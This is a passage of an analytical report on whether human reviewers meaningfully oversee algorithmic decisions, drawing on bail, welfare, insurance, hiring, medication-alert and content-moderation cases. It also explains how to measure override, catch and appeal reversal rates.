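An office that asks reviewers for reasons only when they disagree can remove the imbalance by also asking when they agree. The closest tests of this idea are studies of *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone else. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

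When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may lead pilots to check, or careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Either way, requiring reviewers to give reasons on a form may not make them feel accountable.

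If reviewers spend two minutes writing a reason for each of 300 cases a day, the writing takes ten hours, a sixth of their combined time. Writing reasons only for overrides, at the 10.5 percent rate in the earlier example, would take about one hour. The extra nine hours would achieve little if reviewers pasted "output confirmed" into every box.

The city might achieve more by requiring only that the reviewer name one piece of evidence, other than the software's output, that supports her decision, whether or not she agrees with the software. In the warehouse case, she would have had to name a payslip or a letter from the employer, and would have found that the payslip came from a different company. Reviewers may name evidence they never saw, since even pilots remember signs that were never there, so the city should also compare their answers with its record of which documents they opened.

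## What reviewers have done in deployed systems

Records from deployed systems show how reviewers behave over months or years when they have managers, backlogs and jobs to lose, unlike students at a flight simulator. But hardly anyone knows which of the software's outputs were wrong, so a record may show that reviewers agreed with the software without showing whether they should have.

### Job centres, insurers and recruiters

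Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored every entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 permitted answers. A third of people ended up in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting any help.

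Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. This apparent rubber-stamping doesn't mean that the clerks trusted the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. HIIG notes that the rules also made it difficult to move someone to another category. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the system's scientific appearance helped to justify keeping its workings secret. That secrecy would have left clerks with little basis for challenging a profile.

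Psychology alone can't explain such a low figure. *How Context Matters* finds that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology all affect how frontline staff oversee the Polish system. The figure also can't measure how many profiles were wrong, because no later event proves that someone belonged in profile II. Poland's human rights commissioner eventually took the system to the Constitutional Court, but mainly objected that parliament had not set out in law which data it could use.

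At Cigna, an American health insurer, software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and passed mismatches to a company doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical file, and a former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches.

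Cigna replied that the software speeds up payment for routine claims, and that its reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care. A patient may still get the bill, however. The reported times don't show how many denials were wrong. Reading the file may change nothing if a plan plainly excludes a test, but a doctor who never opens the file can't find the patient for whom the test was justified. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by patients go ahead.

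Staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, reportedly had targets for agreeing with nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3 percent of the estimate, and later within 1 percent, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the target applied to an average, a case manager could still give one patient longer, but would have to shorten another patient's stay to compensate. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

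Staff have to meet a target like this whether or not the estimates are right, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimates are good. Patients' families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a central question is whether they did. The ruling did not establish that the families' allegations were true.

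#### Recruiters who read only the best applications

Reviewers may examine some cases properly and others not at all. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) describes the British regulator's look at employers that use software to score job applicants. Managers with many applications were often unlikely to look at the low-scoring ones. This suggested that the software was in effect making some of the decisions, although most of the employers believed that it only helped their managers make them.

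In the ICO's case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicks the button.

Suppose the software rates 40 candidates green, 60 amber and 100 red, and a reviewer rejects 25 of the greens after reading carefully. She has departed from the software in 25 of 200 cases, which looks like active review, but no red candidate could have benefited from it.

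The ICO tells employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to accept that some decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's findings concern how managers worked, so they don't show how many rejected candidates would have been good at the job.

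### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Judges have more independence than job-centre clerks, and courts record what happens after their decisions. In much of the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial, and may require *money bail*, a payment for release. The judge is supposed to consider whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime.

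Kentucky has given judges a risk assessment since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version introduced in March 2011, which had 12 questions worth up to 24 points. For example, a defendant got seven points for a new charge while another case was pending, and two for not having lived at a verified local address for at least a year. Judges saw the score only as "low risk" (0 to 5 points), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high" (14 or more).

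In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Until then, judges had released only 32 percent of these defendants without money bail. The risk score stayed the same, so any change in the judges' decisions could show the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the prediction.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the high-risk line, who got the recommendation, with those just above it, who did not:

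- After the law, release without money bail was 13.7 percentage points more common just below the line.
- Before the law, the gap was already 6.1 points, because judges saw different risk labels on either side and the defendants' records differed too. Subtracting this leaves 7.6 points.
- The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently ignored. Allowing for this leaves 6.2 points.

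Only 16 percent of the defendants near the cutoff would otherwise have avoided money bail, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points is a relative rise of almost 40 percent. Albright estimates the effect at 30 to 40 percent.

The likely reason is that the legislature's recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but they can't see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Under the new law, a judge who released a moderate-risk defendant could point to the recommendation. The court data don't record this motive directly, but Albright's interpretation fits the pattern better than the idea that judges had learned something new about the defendants.

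Judges did not follow the recommendation equally for White and Black defendants. The recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than White defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants had high scores.

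These figures don't prove that any particular override was wrong, since judges also knew the details of the charge. Part of the gap may reflect where people lived. Megan Stevenson, who studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for different trends across regions. She also found that the law increased releases only slightly and that judges drifted back to their old habits, so a study of only the first few months would have overestimated the law's effect.

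Elections can make judges more cautious. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. A rise in agreement with the software therefore doesn't necessarily mean it has become more accurate or that judges trust it more.

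### Whether judges' overrides were any good

Neither Kentucky study shows which overrides were good, because each measures only how judges responded to a recommendation. To evaluate the overrides, researchers need to know how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54 percent of its recommendations to detain and 12 percent of its recommendations to release, for an overall override rate of 18 percent.

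Some judges override the algorithm because they want to release more people than its designers did, which isn't evidence of how skilled they are. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers compare those 80 with the 80 the algorithm scored as least risky. If more of the judge's 80 miss court or get arrested, the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

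The judge will have jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues estimate this from other judges' decisions. The city's shift system assigns cases almost at random, so judges who work the same shifts see similar defendants. In an invented example, one judge releases 80 percent of a group and 10 percent of those released misbehave, while another releases 90 percent and 12 percent misbehave. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14 percent for the whole group. The researchers repeat this for groups below different risk scores to estimate the algorithm's results at each judge's release rate.

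On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about somebody else's violent arrest. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. Years of experience made no clear difference, but the better judges were much less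 likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results depend on the line being a good guide to people whom judges rarely release. Without the near-random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anything from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The estimates are also too imprecise to identify the good judges, so the city couldn't simply let only the best tenth of them override the algorithm. The results also don't show how well judges could do if they talked to defendants properly, because judges in this court usually decide from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes.

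#### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about the defendant. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) analyse preliminary data from this experiment, which they describe as the first randomised trial of the score.

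Their method divides defendants into those who would offend only if released, those who would offend whatever the judge decided, and those who would not offend either way. A useful score should make the judge stricter with the first group and more lenient with the last. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, so the researchers estimate the groups from the recorded facts. This assumes that the judge wasn't acting on relevant facts missing from the data, and they test how much the results change if she was. Overall, giving the judge the score had little effect on decisions.

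Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the randomisation in a way that needs fewer assumptions. These invented figures show the idea:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Released without cash bail** | 800 | 780 |
| **Released, then offended** | 100 | 90 |
| **Released, did not offend** | 700 | 690 |

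Because the researchers assigned cases at random, each column should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. The judge with the score released ten fewer of these people and ten fewer harmless people, so she must have imposed cash bail on ten more of each. The score therefore prevented ten errors and caused ten others. This calculation doesn't require knowing how any individual defendant would have behaved after a different decision, but it does assume that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

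In the actual trial, the score did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have been worse. The second finding seems to contradict results from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm did better than most judges.

The two studies measure different things, however. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed and compare how well judges and the algorithm choose which people to release. Ben-Michael and Greiner also count errors that come from being too strict or too lenient overall. An algorithm that ranks defendants well can still make many mistakes if its designers set it to recommend cash bail too often. The places, judges and scores also differed, so a court that wants to remove its judges' power to override would need evidence from its own cases.

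Judges elsewhere vary just as much in how they respond to scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research finding that Virginia judges held widely different views of risk assessments and varied in whether they followed them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, reports that judges given the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Without a way to identify the right decisions, it is impossible to tell from that figure whether the judges were careful.

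### Green's argument against relying on review

Ben Green, who co-authored the loan and bail prediction experiments described earlier, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that laws requiring review can do harm when reviewers can't correct the software. He examined 41 documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restricted decisions made without any person. Others required a person to keep discretion over the decision, and the strictest required "meaningful" oversight.

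He argues that governments want to use algorithms that make errors, treat groups unfairly or ignore individual circumstances. When people object to these flaws, governments promise that a person can overrule the output. But he says people mostly fail to spot the errors and often override correct outputs, so the problems remain even though the promise has removed the objections.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in such scores, so it required written warnings and said the score must not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it can only support decisions judges would have made anyway. To improve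 sentences, it has to change some of them, and its errors can then affect sentences too.

Frequent overrides don't reassure him either. If an algorithm is so unreliable that staff must often overrule it, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. The same applies if the algorithm leaves out something essential to the decision, because people tend to give more weight to whatever it measures.

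Green's evidence that people struggle to correct algorithms is strong, and the later results from the mid-Atlantic city support it. But the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County compensated for many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and the Wisconsin judge did better than the score alone. Green's complaint that no policy defines meaningful oversight is also out of date, since Colorado now has a detailed definition. The more important part of his criticism still applies, because Colorado doesn't require a company to show that its reviewers catch errors.

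It is harder to know whether review requirements lead governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject. *Loomis* suggests they can, because the court named judicial discretion as a reason for allowing the score. But a government under pressure to cut costs might have bought the same software with no reviewer. In that case, even a weak requirement could do some good.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the use of "human in the loop" in marketing to environmental claims that make products look cleaner than they are. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. Cigna could truthfully have said that a doctor signed every denial without answering either question.

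### Who gets the blame

Green also argues that human review shifts blame for an algorithm's failures from the people who chose it to the caseworker who uses it, while managers can still take credit when it works. He describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it merely a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations.

The caseworker then takes the blame, a position M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts emphasized the operators' mistakes, although the information they had in the control room was confusing.

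In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had put one person in the car to watch for rare failures, a job people are known to do badly.

In Kentucky, by contrast, the software's recommendation seems to have protected judges from blame. The difference may be due to the reviewers' power and to what they did. A judge who follows an official recommendation can share responsibility with the legislature that wrote it, while a caseworker who follows a bad one may find that she was free to disagree under her employer's policy.

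### Evidence before deployment

Green doesn't want algorithms to replace human reviewers. He proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates basic rights, doesn't suit the decision or isn't trustworthy, even with a reviewer. An agency that plans to rely on review would have to give evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The public would then have to see and approve the justification before the agency could use the system.

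Under this rule, the hypothetical housing office would have to test its caseworkers on claims with known errors before it could promise that they would correct the software's mistakes. If they caught only one in ten outdated wage entries, the office would have to change the caseworkers' job, change the software, or keep making the decisions without the software.

The rule would put responsibility on the managers who choose the system, but the evidence it requires would be hard to get. A short test with planted errors measures how alert staff perform in unusual conditions, and their behaviour can change over time, as that of Kentucky's judges did. Long-term evidence requires using the system, which the rule forbids until the evidence exists. A limited pilot could solve this if the agency set an end date and gave someone outside the agency the power to stop the rollout. A large trial before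 general use is possible, as in breast-cancer screening, but a small town couldn't afford one.

An average result could mislead the public. In one mid-Atlantic city, allowing overrides made decisions worse overall, but the best judges used them well. An agency that tested ten volunteers might easily pick unusually good reviewers and get approval for a system that most of its staff would use badly.

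Chatbots and other general-purpose systems make such tests even harder. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that a face-matching tool has a defined task, so testers can count its errors. A language model that summarises a witness statement may get every fact right but leave out the one that matters, and there may be no agreed correct summary to compare it with. They argue that relying on an officer to check the model's work assumes a kind of output that these models don't produce, and recommend that police stop using them operationally until better evidence exists. An agency could still leave a fact out of a summary on purpose and see whether officers notice, but it would learn little about other mistakes or other tasks.

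### Defending review on other grounds

Many people support human review for reasons other than accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may value human judgment for moral reasons, or regard it as more legitimate than a decision by rule. Accuracy statistics can't refute this view. Someone facing jail may reasonably want a person to take responsibility for the decision, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes.

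Dignity is a good reason to have a judge, but it doesn't justify whatever the judge does. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judge had usually made up her mind before the defendant appeared by video, and she typically asked no questions, so the defendant had little chance to affect her decision. If dignity is the purpose of review, the court should measure whether people get to speak before the decision and whether the judge responds to what they say.

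*Context* provides a different defence. An algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, while a person can notice when the rule doesn't fit. The philosopher Reuben Binns argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgment, at least where a decision involves ethical questions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* argues more narrowly for keeping the power to override because the data may contain errors or the case may have unusual facts. An override would have helped the man with the outdated warehouse job.

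The bail research only partly supports the argument for discretion. The best judges used information that the algorithm lacked, but most judges used it badly. Defenders of discretion therefore need to say which facts reviewers should look for. "Check whether this job still exists" is a much safer instruction than "use your judgment", because somebody can verify the answer. But a list of permitted facts would exclude cases that nobody anticipated, and handling those cases is one of the main reasons for having discretion.

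The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, and argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may sometimes serve them better. Such a right would address the demand for accuracy and also help people who never complain, but it would not give a wrongly rejected applicant a way to show that her record is out of date.

*Contestability* is the ability to challenge a decision and get it changed. Green objects that many people lack the time or knowledge to ask for a review, and he doubts that the reviewer will decide better. Both objections are fair, but his own proposal has a gap, because public approval of a system doesn't resolve a dispute over one man's payslip.

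## Recording outcomes and reading override rates

To find out whether its reviewers help, a deployer needs, besides a count of their overrides, a record of what each reviewer saw and did and the right answer for at least some of the cases. Good software can save the record automatically, but someone has to find the right answers.

### What a review record should contain

For the man with the outdated warehouse job, a useful record might look like this:

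| Field | Invented entry | What the city can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| **System output and version** | Reject, version 3.2 | Whether an update brought new errors |
| **Evidence shown** | Register entry and payslip, both opened | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |
| **Triggering rule** | Register and documents differ by more than a tenth | Which rules find errors and which waste time |
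| **Reviewer's role** | Caseworker, income team | Whether the right people get the case |
| **Time spent** | 14 minutes over two sessions | Whether the work fits the staffing plan |
| **Outcome** | Sent back for proof, then changed | What the review did |
| **Reason** | Job ended, employer's letter on file | What to fix |
| **Later reversal** | None after six months | Whether the decision held up |

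The ICO asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, as well as what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions. A log that covers only overrides omits the approvals, including those where the reviewer missed an error. Ghanem suggests auditing the records for missing fields. If the "evidence shown" field is blank, nobody can tell whether the reviewer overlooked a payslip or was never shown it.

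The outcome field needs at least four options, because a reviewer can uphold an output, change it, send the case back for more information, or pass it to someone senior. How a city counts the cases sent back affects its override rate. Suppose reviewers change 49 of 1,000 outputs immediately and send another 60 back, then change 35 of those 60 when the documents arrive. The override rate is 4.9 percent if the city counts only the immediate changes and 8.4 percent if it also counts the 35.

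The reasons people give for overrides also vary in usefulness. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, wrong doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and often asks them why they are ignoring a warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected these reasons from 23 studies. Some point to a fixable fault, such as an out-of-date medication list or software that misread the prescription. A colleague can check "patient tolerated before" in the patient's file, but for "will monitor", one of the most common reasons, only a later entry can show whether the doctor did so.

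The first outcome recorded for a case may not be the final one. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many doctors who had apparently accepted a warning and changed the order then prescribed the same thing again, so it counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A benefits office could miss an override in the same way if it closed the record as soon as a caseworker clicked "agree" and started a new one when she reopened the claim the next morning.

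### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 claims, and the software got 50 wrong in each batch. The figures are invented.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine errors corrected** | 30 | 10 |
| **Correct outputs spoiled** | 19 | 39 |
| **Override rate** | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| **Catch rate** | 60% | 20% |
| **False-override rate** | 2.0% | 4.1% |
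| **Errors left after review** | 39 | 79 |

Without review, each batch would have had 50 errors. Reviewers A and B have the same override rate, but A removes a net 11 errors and B adds a net 29. Making 49 overrides could leave as few as 1 error if all were right, or as many as 99 if all were wrong.

Ghanem proposes comparing the override rate with the software's measured error rate. The comparison exposes a reviewer who never disagrees with software known to make mistakes. But A and B would both pass, since they override 4.9 percent of outputs and the software gets 5 percent wrong. Setting a target override rate would be no better, because a reviewer can meet it by changing decisions at random.

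The easiest improvement is to have someone recheck the overrides. Of the 49 overrides each reviewer made, the recheck would find that 30 of A's and 10 of B's were right. If each case has only two possible outcomes and every mistake counts the same, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The city can use this test without knowing the software's error rate. But rechecking overrides won't find the 20 errors that A approved, so it can't give A's catch rate.

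### Estimating the catch rate

A city can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by seeding their caseload with known errors. If it plants 200 errors and reviewers catch 120, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a margin of about 7 points (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200)). A margin calculated this way covers the true rate about 95 percent of the time, and halving it takes four times as many planted errors. If ten reviewers each see 20 of the 200, a reviewer who catches 12 has a margin of about 21 points, which is too wide for the city to rank individual reviewers, though it can still use the test to judge the team.

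The false-override rate is harder to pin down. Suppose the city also plants 200 sound outputs and reviewers wrongly change 4 of them, or 2 percent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent. Since correct outputs are so much more common than errors, this matters more than the 7 points:

- With 50 errors per thousand claims, a catch rate of 53 to 67 percent means 27 to 33 corrections.
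- With 950 correct outputs per thousand claims, a false-override rate of 0.5 to 5 percent means 5 to 48 spoiled outputs.

The city couldn't tell from this test alone whether its review helped. It could better estimate the false-override rate by rechecking real overrides, since each wrong override is a correct output that a reviewer changed.

The margin of 7 points also accounts only for chance, not for differences between planted and real errors. Suppose half of the planted errors are stale wage entries, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and half are mistakes about who lives in the household, of which they catch 30 percent. Reviewers then catch 120 out of 200, or 60 percent. If four-fifths of the real errors concern households and the rest are stale wage entries, the catch rate in ordinary work is only 42 percent. The city can correct for this if it knows roughly how common each type of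 error is in its real cases, which is a good reason to build planted cases from errors that auditors and applicants have already found.

The ICO suggests a similar exercise, called mystery shopping, which uses deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Ghanem recommends that reviewers also do some seeded cases without seeing the software's output. If they catch 80 percent of errors without the output and 60 percent with it, the output is probably misleading them. If they catch 60 percent either way, the city should look first at their training, the time they have and the evidence they get.

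### Blind re-review and disagreement

Planted errors only show whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. To check for other kinds, the city can give a random sample of real decisions to a second reviewer who sees neither the software's output nor the first reviewer's decision.

A second reviewer makes mistakes too. Reviewer A approved 951 outputs, of which 20 were wrong. If a second reviewer checks all 951 with the same catch rate and false-override rate as A, and her mistakes are unrelated to A's, she will catch 12 of the 20 errors and disagree with about 19 of the 931 correct outputs. A manager who treated every disagreement as an error by A would be wrong about most of them, and would not know about the 8 errors that both reviewers missed. A third person has to settle the 31 disagreements, preferably with both reviewers' reasons and any evidence that neither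 of them had.

Simple agreement can look impressive when overrides are rare. Two reviewers who each override 5 percent of cases at random will agree on 90.5 percent of them, mostly because both usually leave the output alone. Researchers therefore often use *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

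Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two reviewers can agree on 93 percent of cases and have a kappa of only 0.26.

Reviewers can disagree without either being wrong when the written rule is unclear. For example, if the rule doesn't specify whether a student's paid internship counts as employment, one caseworker may count it and another may not. The city needs to clarify the rule before it can count errors in such cases. Otherwise it will train some staff to stop making a reasonable judgment.

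### When nobody learns what would have happened

In many decisions, the right answer becomes known later, but only for some people. When a borrower stops paying, the bank finds out that it shouldn't have made the loan, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, it never finds out.

A lender's override records can show mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals, because the lender doesn't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose a loan officer overrides the software 60 times in a year, approving 30 applicants it would have refused and refusing 30 it would have approved. Six of the 30 approved applicants default. The log then shows six mistakes, all of them approvals, though the officer may also have refused 25 people who would have repaid. A manager who learned only from the logged mistakes would push the officer to refuse more people.

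The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants just below its cutoff and see how many repay, though this would cost some money. A court can't reasonably release dangerous defendants just to collect data, so the bail researchers relied on differences between strict and lenient judges.

When a decision depends on a rule rather than a prediction, experts can re-examine a random sample of refusals. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general, did this for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private alternatives to the government's Medicare insurance for older and disabled Americans, and they often require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment beforehand.

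HHS OIG randomly sampled 250 authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Medical coding experts checked the files against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians read the records where the question was medical. They estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests met the rules. Within three months, insurers had reversed only 3 percent of the denials, so roughly three-quarters of the wrongly denied requests were still denied.

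The experts checked the rules that insurers had cited for their denials, so the re-review was not blind. If a physician thought the treatment was necessary, the inspectors had a panel of three discuss the case. If the physician agreed with the insurer and had no doubts, nobody looked again, so the estimate may be slightly too low. This kind of re-review can establish that a patient was entitled to a scan, but not whether she became sicker without it.

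### What doctors do with medication alerts

Medication alerts are probably the best-studied source of override data. The software warns the doctor, who overrides the warning by prescribing the drug anyway. Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England instead of relying on logs, and saw them override 69 percent of 199 alerts.

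Many of these alerts are false alarms, so override rates that would be alarming in a benefits office can be reasonable here. If 90 of every 100 warnings are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who judges every warning correctly will override 90. The researchers therefore asked experts, mostly pharmacists and physicians, to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
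|---|---|---|
| **Allergy** | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| **Interaction between drugs** | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| **Dose** | 82–97% | 44–89% |

A higher override rate can go with fewer inappropriate overrides, as in two studies that Poly and colleagues list of alerts about patients with weak kidneys. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues found that doctors overrode 97 percent of these alerts, and experts judged 87.5 percent of the overrides appropriate. In outpatient clinics, Cho and colleagues found that doctors overrode 78 percent, but only 29 percent of the overrides were appropriate. Per 100 alerts, that makes about 12 inappropriate overrides in intensive care and 55 in the clinics. A manager who compared only the override rates would have worried more about intensive care. The patients and criteria differed, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that one group of doctors was better.

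*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors there accepted 40 percent of 24,849 warnings about drug interactions. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 put patients in danger, including 34 that risked serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction that can kill, and 26 that risked heart damage.

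About 68 percent of those overrides were appropriate, which would pass the test of whether more than half are right. But the test treats all mistakes as equally serious, when wrongly accepting an alert may mean choosing a slightly worse drug and wrongly overriding one may put a patient in hospital. The study covered only overrides, so it doesn't show how many of the accepted warnings were false alarms. Because it sampled the prescribers who overrode most, the figure may not hold for their colleagues.

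The experts agreed closely, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97, but the share of drug-interaction overrides they judged appropriate ranged from none in one hospital to 95 percent in another. Some of this spread comes from differences between the alerts, but each research team also wrote its own criteria for appropriateness. Two pharmacists who apply the same criteria can agree almost perfectly even if the criteria are wrong.

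Harm to patients would be a better measure than either. Only five of the 23 studies examined it, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harmful drug effects.

### Appeals as outcome data

An appeal gives the deployer a second decision on a real case without having to plant errors or sample cases. Regulators and companies often publish the results as a *reversal rate*, the share of appeals that end in a different decision. This differs from an error rate, though the two are easy to confuse.

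#### Social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms have reversed 30 percent of them.

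Users can also go to an independent dispute body. The largest set of results is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own policies. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. This happened in 7,378 cases, so the centre's results support three very different figures:

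| How to count | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Overturned, out of cases where the centre saw the content** | 1,714 of 2,907 | 59% |
| **Overturned or decided by default, out of all decisions** | 9,092 of 10,285 | 88% |
| **Overturned after seeing the content, out of all decisions** | 1,714 of 10,285 | 17% |

The centre uses the 59 percent figure, which is the most sensible of the three because it leaves out default decisions, which don't show whether the platform was right. But the cases behind it don't match the mix of eligible disputes. Nearly half were complaints that a platform had left hateful posts online, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 70 percent of those. Account suspensions made up 44 percent of eligible disputes, but platforms so rarely supplied the content that the centre could review fewer than 150, of which it overturned 35 percent. Weighting each type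 of dispute by how often people brought it would give an overall rate of about 49 percent. Even that rate is accurate only if the cases platforms sent were typical, and platforms may have found some kinds easier to send than others.

An overturned decision doesn't always change anything for the user. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions don't bind the platforms, and the centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry them out.

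The approval rate also depends on whether duplicate appeals are counted. *Report Appeals*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, lists 3,255 approved user appeals, 2,960 rejected ones and 1,441 duplicates. The company approved 43 percent of all the appeals it received, or 52 percent excluding duplicates. Comparisons between platforms may become easier, since the first transparency reports in a standard EU format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

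#### Medicare Advantage

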